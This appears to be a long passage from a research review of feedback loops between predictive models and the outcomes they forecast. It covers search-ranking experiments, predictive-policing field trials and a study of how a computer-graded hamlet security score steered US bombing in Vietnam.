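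- The predictions come in steps. If the bank predicts only 0 or 1 and switches at *x* = 0.5, defaults jump by 0.5 at that point. This is the same idea as regression discontinuity. To extend the result to borrowers far from the step, the bank must assume that the effect of a prediction doesn't depend on the borrower's debt.

The first situation gives the strongest evidence. In the second, the answer depends on what shape we assume for the debt effect, and we can't confirm that assumption from the logs.

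The researchers tested the approach on census data with simulated effects. When the predictions were an exact linear function of the features, a model that also used the logged predictions did worse on a new policy than one that ignored them. A little noise in the original predictions fixed this. The simulations followed the researchers' own assumptions, including that people's features don't change in response to the model and that people don't affect one another. The phone users in Kenya broke the first assumption when they changed their behaviour to suit the formula.

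None of this works if the institution didn't store its predictions. It should log each score as it stood at the time, the model version, and what staff actually did. Wisconsin's records didn't include what staff did.

Companies can check estimates from logs with an experiment. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates the effect of Netflix's recommendations from chance variation in what users see. It tests the method with a five-week experiment on eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one kind of title, such as films or shows in a particular language.

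### Separating drift the model causes from other drift

Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when incoming data change but don't identify the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts drift by which part of a causal model has changed, and finds in simulations that different kinds of drift leave different patterns. For example, accuracy can fall while the distribution of features stays the same. Such a pattern can narrow down what changed, but it doesn't show whether a classifier caused the change.

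Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, therefore vary the predictions on purpose. Their test has three steps:

1. Divide cases into two groups by the value of one feature. Predict "yes" for every case in one group and "no" for every case in the other, whatever the model would have said.
2. After a fixed number of cases, swap the two predictions. Keep swapping at regular intervals.
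3. For each class, test whether its cases become more or less common during periods of correct predictions than during periods of wrong ones.

If approving a certain kind of applicant leads more of them to apply, the number of these applicants should rise and fall with the swaps. Outside drift would follow that schedule only by coincidence.

The researchers tried the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. In one set of tests, where correct predictions made similar cases rarer, it detected fairly strong feedback in every run and weaker feedback in half the runs. It also raised an alarm in 10% of runs with no feedback. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate reached as high as 20%, although the statistical test was set at a 1% level, so an agency should not treat a single alarm as proof of feedback.

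The test did not detect simulated feedback, however strong, in credit card data where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. This is a serious limitation for institutions that look for rare offenders. The test also works poorly once a model has stabilized, for the same reason that the stable prediction of 0.25 hid the effect of the patrols. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real dataset with known model-caused drift to test it on.

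A drift detector that looks for rising errors missed the feedback in all their comparisons. Feedback can make a model more accurate, which leaves no rise in errors to detect. Deliberate variation seems hard to avoid here, as it does when estimating a distribution map. Lee and Zrnic's proposed method for finding the best model amid outside drift also relies on it.

### Measured performative power

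*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of how much a firm could change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Each alternative the firm could adopt would change each person's outcome by some amount, and the size of these changes is averaged over the population. Performative power is the largest such average across the alternatives. The measure leaves out the direction of each change, so a high value does not mean the firm is harming anyone.

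Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power for search engines. Their 85 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared. It recorded about 57,000 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. On pages that would normally show a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing both adverts and the box cut its clicks by 66%.

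These figures are lower bounds, because Google could make much larger changes than the extension did. The researchers kept the changes small partly because a user who notices bad results may search differently afterwards. An experiment on Bing for a European Commission investigation had ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. The volunteers were people the researchers contacted personally, so they may not be typical. But the Commission had found an effect of similar size in the UK for a drop of two places.

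Agarwal and Sen used a similar extension to measure the effect of Google's AI summaries. On searches that triggered a summary, the group with summaries hidden clicked through to 0.61 ordinary results per search, and the group with summaries visible clicked through to 0.38, or 38% fewer. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often. A difference there would have suggested that the groups were not comparable.

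Clicks are easy to study because they happen immediately and a browser records all of them. The same method would be much harder to apply to policing, where the outcome may take years to appear and the action can do serious harm.

### When randomising is unacceptable

A hospital can usually defend a held-out group if doctors don't know whether the new care helps, or if there isn't enough for everyone. Randomizing coercion is harder to justify. Adding random people to an arrest list would punish people the police have no grounds to arrest. Randomly sparing people already on the list is easier to defend, since they are no worse off than before. But if the arrests do prevent violence, the risk falls on potential victims who never agreed to it.

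When an agency lacks the capacity to act on everyone, people are often already selected partly by chance, as in the tax audits. A deliberate lottery among people with similar scores would be no more arbitrary, and the agency would learn from it. This argument works only if the action is lawful and justified for everyone in the lottery, so it cannot justify choosing at random whom to bomb. Police also could not use the method of Gower-Winter and colleagues to decide on arrests, because it requires deliberately misclassifying people. The law can rule out milder experiments too. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that regulations stop lenders from setting interest rates at random.

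An agency may still be able to randomise a less serious intervention. A tax office could send a plainer second letter to a random half of the people who ignored the first, and see how many of its supposed offenders turn out to have valid claims. A police force could randomise the order in which districts start a programme that all of them will eventually get. Independent examiners could check a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many the classifier misses. If cases are assigned to officials by rota and some officials are stricter than others, the agency can use the rota as an instrumental variable without running a new experiment.

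If nothing can be randomised and there is no natural experiment to use, an analyst can still calculate limits on the effect. Suppose the probation service supervises everyone above its cut-off, and 30% of them reoffend. Without supervision the figure could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, so supervision might have raised reoffending by up to 30 points or lowered it by up to 70. Suppose also that 40% of the unsupervised people just below the cut-off reoffend. If people above the cut-off would reoffend at least as often without supervision, then supervision would have lowered their reoffending by at least 10 points. That assumption is reasonable if the score ranks people by risk, but a score trained on the results of past supervision might not rank them that way.

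## What police field studies found

Police departments have randomised some parts of predictive policing, usually which map officers carried or which districts got an extra car. These trials provide evidence about whether patrols reduced recorded crime over a few months, and more limited evidence about feedback.

### Los Angeles: an algorithm against an analyst

The best-known trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the algorithm behind PredPol with human crime analysts. The algorithm and the analysts each mapped 20 boxes, 150 metres wide, where they predicted burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. A random draw then decided which map officers got for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know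 there were two kinds. They visited the boxes when they had time between calls.

Mohler and colleagues estimated that, over 510 days, an average amount of patrolling with the algorithm's maps cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

Randomisation doesn't fully protect the 7.4% figure. It comes from comparing days with more patrol time in the boxes to days with less, and a day with a lot of crime leaves officers less time to visit boxes. Some of the link between patrols and low crime may therefore run from crime to patrols. The random draw allows a cleaner comparison, between algorithm days and analyst days. On the paper's own counts, there were about 1% fewer target crimes on algorithm days, and chance could move that figure by about 6 points either way. This fits the claimed advantage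 of about 4 points, but it also fits no advantage at all. Brantingham and colleagues later accepted that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts'. (Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three other authors of the 2015 paper sat on its board of advisers.)

The trial also contained a kind of held-out group. In the Southwest division, the algorithm kept making forecasts on the 117 days when officers carried the analyst's map. On those days, 4.7% of the target crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes, compared with 3.9% on the 117 days when officers patrolled those boxes. A self-defeating prediction would produce such a drop, but the two figures are based on 46 and 38 crimes, so the drop could easily be chance.

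### Arrests under the two maps

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm's maps led to more arrests of Black and Latino people than the analyst's maps did. They found no sign of this across whole divisions. Of the Black, Latino and White people arrested in North Hollywood, 72% were Black or Latino under both maps. The share in Foothill was 80% under both. In Southwest, it was 96% with the analyst's map and 97% with the algorithm's.

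Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Their explanation is supported by arrests per recorded crime, which stayed about level in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill. If officers had simply been discovering more offences and making arrests for them, each one would have added one to both counts and raised the ratio.

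The test for racial differences inside the boxes was weak, though. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of the 102 arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% of the 208 arrests in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

Any bias shared by the two kinds of patrol also cancels out of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. They are more pessimistic about systems that forecast from arrests or from offences where officers have discretion.

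### Why the trial could miss a slow loop

Semsar and colleagues point out that the arrest study did not examine where police concentrated after long use of the algorithm. The study's design would have made this very hard to see, because both maps used the same crime records. If an officer following the algorithm's map recorded an extra incident on Monday, that record could influence either map on Tuesday.

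If a loop steadily raised one neighbourhood's share of arrests from 50% to 60% over 240 days, the share would average about 55% on both algorithm days and analyst days, because both were scattered through the whole period. The comparison would show no difference, even though the loop had moved a tenth of all arrests to that neighbourhood.

The Foothill trial was also short. It lasted 172 days, while the algorithm learned from the past 365 days of crime, so more than half of the data behind its last map came from before the trial began. Patrols had little opportunity to add to those data, since victims usually report the target crimes.

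To detect a feedback loop that builds over years, a department would have to keep whole divisions on one kind of map for years and train each division's model only on its own records. Mohler and colleagues suggest randomising by week or leaving gaps between the two conditions. That would reduce any effect of one day's patrols on the next day's crime, but the slower loop would still affect both maps.

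The algorithm's boxes moved much less than the analysts' did. After 30 days, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were still in the same places, compared with 3% of the Southwest analyst's. People living in those boxes would have had far more repeated contact with police if the department had used the algorithm every day.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a smaller trial from June to December 2012. Three districts sent overtime patrols to blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime, and three similar districts sent them to places where property crimes had recently clustered. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), a report for the research institute RAND, found no significant difference in crime between the two groups.

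In two of the three treatment districts, which shared a commander, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts in the first four months. Monthly officer hours fell by more than 60% across the programme, and the early reduction in crime disappeared. It is hard to say what caused that reduction, because those two districts also used different tactics. Officers there stopped people for minor violations, asked them about local property crime, and searched those with warrants or serious records.

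Shreveport's model used juvenile arrests and calls about disorder as well as past property crime, so officers' activity could affect later forecasts. Any such effect was slow, since the predicted hot spots changed so little that staff decided to rerun the model only once a month.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomised 20 police districts among four conditions. In some districts, officers only heard about the predicted areas at roll call. Others also had a marked or unmarked car that patrolled almost only those areas, and the remaining districts carried on as usual. The first three-month phase, in 2015, covered property crime, and the second, which ended in January 2016, covered violent crime.

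Marked cars were associated with 31% less property crime in the predicted areas, but the 95% interval runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no clear difference. Deterrence would produce this pattern if offenders respond to police they can see. In the violence phase, recorded crime was higher in the marked-car and roll-call districts, but those differences were also well within what chance could produce.

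The predicted areas in the five ordinary districts had only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in three months. A 31% cut in 68 crimes is about 21 crimes. Taylor and Ratcliffe, in *Was the pope to blame?*, examined alternative designs for such a trial and found only one with acceptable statistical power, which used larger areas with more crime. A non-significant result in trials like these is therefore weak evidence that the intervention had no effect.

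Philadelphia's software slightly randomised which top-ranked areas it showed, because officers in another city had got bored of visiting the same places every day. A department that stored the scores could use this randomness to measure the effect of a prediction, much as a bank could by adding noise to its predicted risks.

### Boxes that the police stopped seeing

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), the most informative study for feedback, examined a natural experiment in an unnamed US jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. Each shift, officers received the 24 highest-risk boxes in their district. On 20 November 2019, the jurisdiction added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used for the daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. In the background, PredPol kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes.

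Jabri could therefore compare boxes of the old kind when officers saw them with boxes of that kind when they didn't. She controlled for each place's usual crime level, its recent crimes, and whether it also appeared on the new list. The data cover May 2019 to March 2020.

| Outcome, per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of showing the box | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
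| Serious property and violent crime | 9.35 | −2.91 | 1.48 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 | 0.26 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.68 | +0.78 | 0.43 |

The fall in serious crime is about 30% of the average, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 60%. Jabri had no data on where patrols actually went, so she measured the effect of showing officers a box. She takes the extra calls about gunfire as a sign that officers did go to the boxes. They may have heard shots and called them in, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby.

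She also found that showing a box widened racial gaps in arrests. For serious violent crime, arrests of White people fell and arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, while she found no clear change for White or Hispanic people. These estimates are less certain than her estimates for crime. The racial difference for violent crime had a *p*-value of 0.085 in the boxes themselves and 0.019 when she included the surrounding boxes.

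This is consistent with the Los Angeles result because the two studies made different comparisons. Brantingham and colleagues compared the racial mix of arrests from an algorithm's patrols with the mix from an analyst's patrols, while Jabri compared the mix in a place when it was on the patrol list with the mix when it wasn't. The algorithm's and the analyst's patrols could both widen the racial gap in arrests by the same amount.

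To check her main estimate, Jabri used a regression discontinuity design around PredPol's cut-off. She didn't have the risk scores, so she trained a neural network to reproduce PredPol's choices and used its output as a substitute. She estimated a 64% fall in serious crime. The method requires the substitute score to predict the choices perfectly, but hers was right 92% of the time, and she dropped the boxes it got wrong. Those boxes are likely to include many of the borderline cases that the design depends on, so I put much less weight on the 64% than on the main estimate. The check also covers only crime, not arrests.

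### Does crime move elsewhere?

Jabri found no sign that crime moved to neighbouring boxes. When she counted each box together with the eight around it, serious crime fell by 4.8 per 1,000, more than in the central box alone. In Philadelphia, the marked-car areas had about 40% fewer shifts with a property crime in the eight hours after the car left. That result was not statistically significant either, but it does not support the idea that offenders waited for the car to leave.

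Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past within a short time. About 63% said they would commit the crime at another time or place, and 23% said they would give up for the day.

A much larger experiment in Bogotá also points towards displacement. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-based interventions at scale*, 2021) worked with the city to randomise 1,919 high-crime streets, some of which got double the usual patrols for eight months. Property crime appeared to move to nearby streets, while the evidence on serious violence was more encouraging. These were ordinary hot spots, which stay in one place long enough for offenders to learn where the police are. Jabri suggests that PredPol boxes may displace less crime because they can change every shift, but that argument is weaker in Los Angeles,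 where the boxes persisted.

### What contact does to people

None of these trials followed the people officers stopped. *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops on adolescent black and Latino boys* (Del Toro et al., 2019) did, surveying ninth and tenth graders four times. Boys police had stopped reported more delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier delinquency. Psychological distress accounted for part of the link.

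The boys reported their own behaviour, so the increase could not have come from police recording more of their offences. But the stops were not randomised, and boys who spend time with older offenders, for example, might be more likely both to be stopped and to get into trouble later. If the effect is real, patrols that make many stops could reduce crime at first but increase it later, after trials as short as Shreveport's or Philadelphia's have ended.

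Contact is more concentrated when police target named people. Chicago scored residents on their risk of involvement in gun violence, and officers visited some of them with warnings. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, RAND's evaluation of the first version found no reduction in gun violence. People on the list were more likely to be arrested, but no less likely to be shot. The extra arrests could mean that the list picked out active offenders, or that officers looked at listed people first when they needed a suspect. Arrest records can't separate these explanations. If the second is right and arrests also raise a person's score, being listed would lead to arrests that raise the score further.

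Chicago ended the programme in 2019, after its inspector general criticised unreliable scores and consequences for people whose arrests never led to a conviction. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office began keeping a list of likely future offenders in 2011. According to a news investigation republished by the AI Incident Database, at least one in ten people on the list were minors. Many of them had only one or two arrests, yet deputies made thousands of checks on them.

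### Current use

US police still use predictive tools, and the newer ones draw on more than crime records. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026) describes products that combine sources such as vehicle registrations and social media posts, often with no mechanism for oversight. With such data, more kinds of behaviour can change a person's score. For example, people who know that police read their posts may post less.

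Police have adopted predictive tools faster than they have evaluated them. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police adopted such tools without first assessing their long-term effects in the city. Joh (2025), in *Police Technology Experiments*, argues that new police technologies amount to uncontrolled experiments on people, without the ethical safeguards required of researchers. A department that introduces a system everywhere at once also has no comparison group against which to measure its effects.

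### How much of the loop has anyone observed?

| Study | Length | Source of outcomes | Could patrols add to the forecasting data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 167 to 239 days per division | Reported crime and arrests | Very little, since victims report most of the target crimes |
| Shreveport | 7 months | Recorded property crime | Yes, through juvenile arrests |
| Philadelphia | Two phases of 3 months | Recorded crime | Probably little, for the same reason as in Los Angeles |
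| Jabri's jurisdiction | About 9 months | Recorded crime, calls and arrests | Yes, through calls about shots fired |

All four studies inferred changes in behaviour from police records, and none checked the records against a victim survey. The inference is fairly safe for car theft and burglary, which victims report whether or not an officer is nearby, but unsafe for traffic offences, which officers mostly discover themselves.

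The Oakland simulation assumed that sending officers to a place raises its recorded crime by 20%. In Jabri's data, showing a box lowered serious crime by 2.91 per 1,000 and raised calls about gunfire by 0.58. Combined, these incidents, which are roughly the kinds PredPol was using, fell by about 24%. If the software counts them equally, a patrolled box would tend to drop down the ranking, and patrols would move on. Traffic incidents rose by an estimated 47% or so, more than twice what the simulation assumed. The jurisdiction didn't forecast from traffic incidents, but a department that did could expect its patrols to keep returning to the same places.

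There is field evidence from one jurisdiction, with wide margins of error, that patrols change crime records and that the direction of the change depends on the type of crime. The rest of the runaway loop, in which altered records draw in more patrols year after year, has been shown only in simulations. The data needed to look for it in the field may already exist. Investigators obtained more than 7 million PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021 and examined 38 cities and counties, in work republished by the AI Incident Database. With patrol logs and victims' reports from the same places, researchers could test whether the prediction boxes became concentrated on the same streets faster than crime did.

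## A scoring algorithm that guided bombing in Vietnam

The police trials were too short to show how changed records affected later forecasts. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) does this for a wartime system. From 1970 to 1972, US planners in South Vietnam used a computer-generated security grade for each hamlet, a small settlement within a village, to help choose where to bomb. The grade came from a regular questionnaire, so the effects of bombing a hamlet could change its next grade. The enemy was the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and many of its fighters were part-time guerrillas who lived in the hamlets and looked like everyone else.

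### How the system graded a hamlet

The US and South Vietnam started the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967. At first, US district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that these grades did not always match actual conditions, so the US hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective version. It worked like this:

1. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and others quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents.
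2. A mainframe computer sorted most of the answers into 19 groups. For each group, it began by giving the hamlet a 20% chance of belonging to each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
3. After each answer, it revised those chances with Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely that answer was in each class.
4. It counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, and calculated the expected score.
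5. It rounded the expected score to the nearest whole number.
6. It combined the 19 rounded sub-scores, two or three at a time, until a single grade remained.

Suppose a sub-score used only two questions: whether armed insurgents entered inhabited parts of the hamlet that month, and whether insurgents tax goods moving to or from the village. The adviser answers "no" to both. The questions are real and appear in Dell and Querubin's appendix, but the probabilities here are invented.

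| Class | Starting chance | Chance of "no" to first question | Chance after first answer | Chance of "no" to second question | Chance after second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 points) | 20% | 90% | 36% | 90% | 60.7% |
| B (4 points) | 20% | 80% | 32% | 50% | 30.0% |
| C (3 points) | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 7.5% |
| D (2 points) | 20% | 20% | 8% | 10% | 1.5% |
| E (1 point) | 20% | 10% | 4% | 5% | 0.4% |

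The expected score is 4.49, which the computer rounds to 4, or B. If the table had given an A hamlet a 95% chance of a "no" to the second question instead of 90%, the same two answers would have produced 4.51, which rounds to 5, or A.

The real probabilities were not precise enough to justify such a distinction. For one sub-score, the designers asked military field officers to estimate the probabilities. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. Applying Bayes' rule one answer at a time also treats each answer as separate evidence, so several answers about the same guerrilla visit could move a score too far.

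A small difference in one sub-score did not always change the final grade. The computer combined two rounded sub-scores by averaging them and rounding down. Suppose one hamlet has a first sub-score of 4.51, which rounds to 5, and another has 4.49, which rounds to 4. If the second sub-score rounds to 5 in both hamlets, the first hamlet averages 5 and gets an A, while the other averages 4.5, which is rounded down to 4, and gets a B. If the second sub-score is 4 in both, the averages are 4.5 and 4, and both hamlets get a B.

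### From grades to air strikes

In a summary for VoxEU, Dell and Querubin wrote that Air Force planners saw only the rounded scores and that the US used the scoring to decide which places to bomb. In their full paper, they more cautiously describe hamlet security as one of several factors in targeting, including enemy movements and the positions of friendly troops, and note that much of the targeting record is still classified.

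Corps commanders planned over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam in advance, under a quota, rather than in response to real-time intelligence. The military had simplified the paperwork so that it could approve more of these planned attacks. A planner with a quota to fill and little information about a hamlet had reason to rely on its grade. Among hamlets close to the line between A and B, those graded A had strikes nearby in about 5% of months, and those graded B in about 10%.

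### Comparing hamlets at the thresholds

The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct them. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, a US Army post in Washington. The advisers' answers had survived on computer tapes that lawyers subpoenaed during a lawsuit involving IBM. Using the tables and the answers, they could reproduce every rounded score on the tapes.

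They then calculated how far each hamlet was from the nearest threshold where its final grade would change, and compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it. This regression discontinuity design uses the side of the threshold a hamlet fell on as an instrument for bombing. Each of about 12,200 hamlets enters the comparison once, the first time it comes near a threshold, because bombing could affect whether it comes near one again.

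Scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points (standard error 1.4) in the following quarter. The average share was 28%.

The most convincing check comes from 1969, when the system was a pilot and the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them to planners. The estimated effect of falling below a threshold on the share of months with strikes was −1.6 points (standard error 1.9), which is consistent with no effect but not with a rise of 5.4 points. If hamlets just below the thresholds had been more dangerous in a way that attracted bombs regardless of their scores, the gap should have appeared in 1969 too.

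Advisers could hardly have pushed a hamlet over a threshold on purpose, because the probabilities were secret and the calculation needed one of the most powerful computers of the time. If they had done this often, the number of hamlets would also jump at the thresholds, and it does not.

The two groups were similar before scoring on most of more than 40 characteristics, including earlier strikes and insurgent attacks. But hamlets just below a threshold were already 3.6 points less likely to have ample manufactured goods for sale. Dell and Querubin attribute such differences to chance, which is plausible with so many comparisons. However, the gap was about the same size after scoring, so their finding that bombing made these goods scarcer is doubtful.

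The grade could also have affected hamlets in ways other than bombing. Dell and Querubin checked 11 measures of ground troops, naval attacks, local militias and development teams, and found no jump in any of them the following quarter. The only other programme they found that used hamlet grades directly had ended before their study period.

At three of the four thresholds between grades, hamlets on either side differed in both bombing and later security. At the threshold between C and D, hamlets on both sides had strikes in about half of all months, and their later security differed little. We would expect this pattern if the grade affected security only through bombing, although only 16% of the hamlets were near the threshold between C and D.

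### What the bombing did to the hamlets

Hamlets just below a threshold also had more strikes in the long run. From the next quarter until the US withdrew in January 1973, their share of months with strikes was 4.4 percentage points higher. They were about 4.5 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad in a given quarter. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that each extra point in the share of months with strikes made a squad about 1.03 points more likely. The average hamlet had strikes in 26% of months, so Dell and Querubin estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount made a squad 27 points more likely.

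They calculated the other effects in the same way. The intervals below follow from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village guerrilla squad present | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Insurgents' political organisation active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Insurgent base nearby | 22% | +30 | +8 to +51 |
| Insurgent attack during the month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
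| Government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 | −40 to −1 |
| Primary school within reach | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to +0.5 |

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Nearly every estimate points towards a stronger insurgency and a weaker government, but most of the intervals only just exclude zero, and the interval for attacks includes zero.

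The estimates are also extrapolations. Falling below a threshold changed bombing by 4.4 points, and Dell and Querubin multiply the result by about six, assuming that each extra month of strikes does the same harm. Some of the results can't hold for the average hamlet. If average bombing made a nearby base 30 points more likely, and 22% of hamlets had one, the share without bombing would have been −8%.

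A guerrilla squad could be as small as two people, so the estimates don't show how many fighters the insurgency gained. US strategists hoped to reach a "crossover point", when insurgent deaths and defections would exceed new recruits. Dell and Querubin can't compare losses with recruitment because they think the military's counts of insurgents killed are exaggerated and include civilians.

They think anger was probably the main reason people joined the Viet Cong. The damage to the local economy seems to have been smaller than the damage to security, and to have come later. RAND interviewed 2,400 prisoners and defectors, and volunteers were more likely than draftees to report grievances against the government. But volunteers were also more likely to report economic hardship, so the interviews don't rule out poverty as a cause.

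### How bombing lowered the next grade

The system's grades could affect its later inputs without anyone retraining it. The probability tables stayed the same, and although officials changed how the sub-scores were combined between 1970 and 1971, new grades mostly reflected new answers. Dell and Querubin combined the security answers into an estimated chance that a hamlet was in the more secure of two groups. An average level of bombing lowered that chance by 19 percentage points in one quarter, from an average of 65%. The worse answers were then used to calculate the hamlet's next grade.

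Suppose the two-question sub-score in the earlier example is the hamlet's whole grade. Its score of 4.49 gives it a B, and a planner approves a strike that an A would have prevented. Some residents join the guerrillas. At the next assessment, the adviser reports that armed insurgents entered the hamlet "sporadically". If that answer has a 2% chance in an A hamlet, 6% in a B, 20% in a C, and 30% in a D or an E, the score falls to 3.05 and the hamlet becomes a C. In the real data, C hamlets near a threshold had strikes in 30% to 50% of months. An almost identical hamlet that scored 4.51 keeps its A as long as its answers stay the same.

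The B grade was a self-fulfilling prediction. An official who compared grades with later events would have found that B hamlets became less secure than A hamlets, even when the two had started out alike, and could have taken this as proof that the grades were accurate.

The extra strikes lasted much longer than one quarter. If a low grade had affected bombing only in the quarter after scoring, the initial 5.4-point difference would average less than 0.7 points over eight quarters, but the actual long-run difference was 4.4 points. Dell and Querubin attribute this to the loop, in which bombing worsens security and the lower score brings more bombing.

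Some of the persistence may have a simpler cause. A hamlet whose answers never changed would get the same score every quarter and stay just below the threshold, whether or not bombing affected it. So the lasting difference in strikes doesn't measure how strong the loop was. A better measure would be how much further the unrounded scores fell in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above. Dell and Querubin have published their data and code, so other researchers could calculate it.

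The average share of months with strikes fell from 36% before scoring to 26% afterwards, while the US was withdrawing its troops. This national decline hid the loop's effect on some hamlets, which were worse off than they would have been without it.

### Whether the records can be trusted

The data on the strikes and on most of the outcomes come from the advisers' questionnaire. An adviser who knew about a strike might have reported more insurgents to justify it, or fewer to show that it had worked. Overreporting could produce the main result even if bombing had no effect.

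Critics of the system mostly had other complaints. A former officer wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily, left them to subordinates, and inflated the answers over time to show progress. Those habits would add noise for hamlets on both sides of a threshold, so they would not by themselves create a gap.

Dell and Querubin compared the results with three other kinds of evidence:

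- Separate military records show more US ground operations and attacks near the bombed hamlets in later quarters. This suggests that commanders also thought security there had worsened, but they may have relied on the same advisers' reports.
- Vietnamese interviewers surveyed residents, who reported more insurgent terrorism in hamlets just below a threshold and rated officials and police as less effective. This evidence is more independent, but the survey covered only six hamlets per province each month, and some months are missing.
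- South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the questionnaire for a year after the US left. The estimated effect in that year was not clearly different, although the American advisers no longer had anything to justify.

Together, these make it unlikely that misreporting explains the whole result. None of them is precise enough to confirm the 27-point figure.

Missing data may hide some of the harm. Advisers collected no answers for hamlets under Viet Cong control, which made up about 3% of the monthly records. If bombing pushed some hamlets fully under Viet Cong control, they would have dropped out of the data just as their security became worst.

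### Whether people or fighters moved

A hamlet could also become more hostile because its less hostile residents left. Some US strategists wanted bombing to drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily. Dell and Querubin conclude that few people moved as a result, but their estimate is so imprecise that average bombing could have lowered population growth by 12 percentage points per quarter or raised it by 9. If government supporters were more likely to flee, some of the apparent recruitment was a change in who remained.

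Insurgents might also have moved into bombed hamlets from nearby ones, leaving their total number unchanged. Dell and Querubin looked for this in neighbouring places within 10 kilometres and in the same Viet Cong administrative district. If fighters had moved, the neighbours should have become safer. Most of the long-run estimates suggest the opposite, and in densely settled areas security within 10 kilometres appears to have worsened too. Relocation is also less likely because the village squads consisted of local people.

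An average level of bombing also made it 17 percentage points more likely that friendly ground troops operated nearby in a given month. Since these troops did not respond to the grade immediately, they probably came because security had worsened. The long-run estimates therefore combine the effect of the bombs with the effect of any fighting that followed.

### Which bombing the estimates describe

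The results apply to places that US forces bombed because of a low grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the comparison does not measure the effects of such strikes. About 81% of the hamlets were near the A–B or B–C lines, which put them among the more secure, and only 3% were near the D–E line. The study does not show that bombing a known insurgent base always backfires.

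The Vietnamese estimates also reflect how imprecise the weapons were. The F-105, a common bomber, dropped half its bombs more than 447 feet from the target. Smaller aircraft often carried napalm and cluster bombs. The questionnaire also did not separate air strikes from artillery fire. When few people in a hamlet are insurgents and the weapon can't be aimed at them alone, most of those it hits will be civilians. A modern strike on one identified person could kill far fewer bystanders for each insurgent, so the estimates can't be applied directly to drones.

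Dell and Querubin argue that the results are still relevant because insurgents now hide more closely among civilians and targeting remains imperfect. That is a reason to expect the same kind of harm, but not the same amount. However accurate the bombs are, the loop can occur whenever an attack causes the system that selects the next target to rate a place as more dangerous.

### Other evidence on bombing and insurgency

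An earlier study by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas also found that bombing in Vietnam strengthened the insurgency. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study Aerial Bombing Ineffective for U.S. in Vietnam Conflict* (2011) describes how they used hamlet ratings to study bombing in September 1969. They used insurgent activity in July and August as an instrument for that bombing. Dell and Querubin object that earlier insurgent activity probably affects later activity directly, not only through bombing. Both studies use ratings from the same system, so they would share any errors in it.

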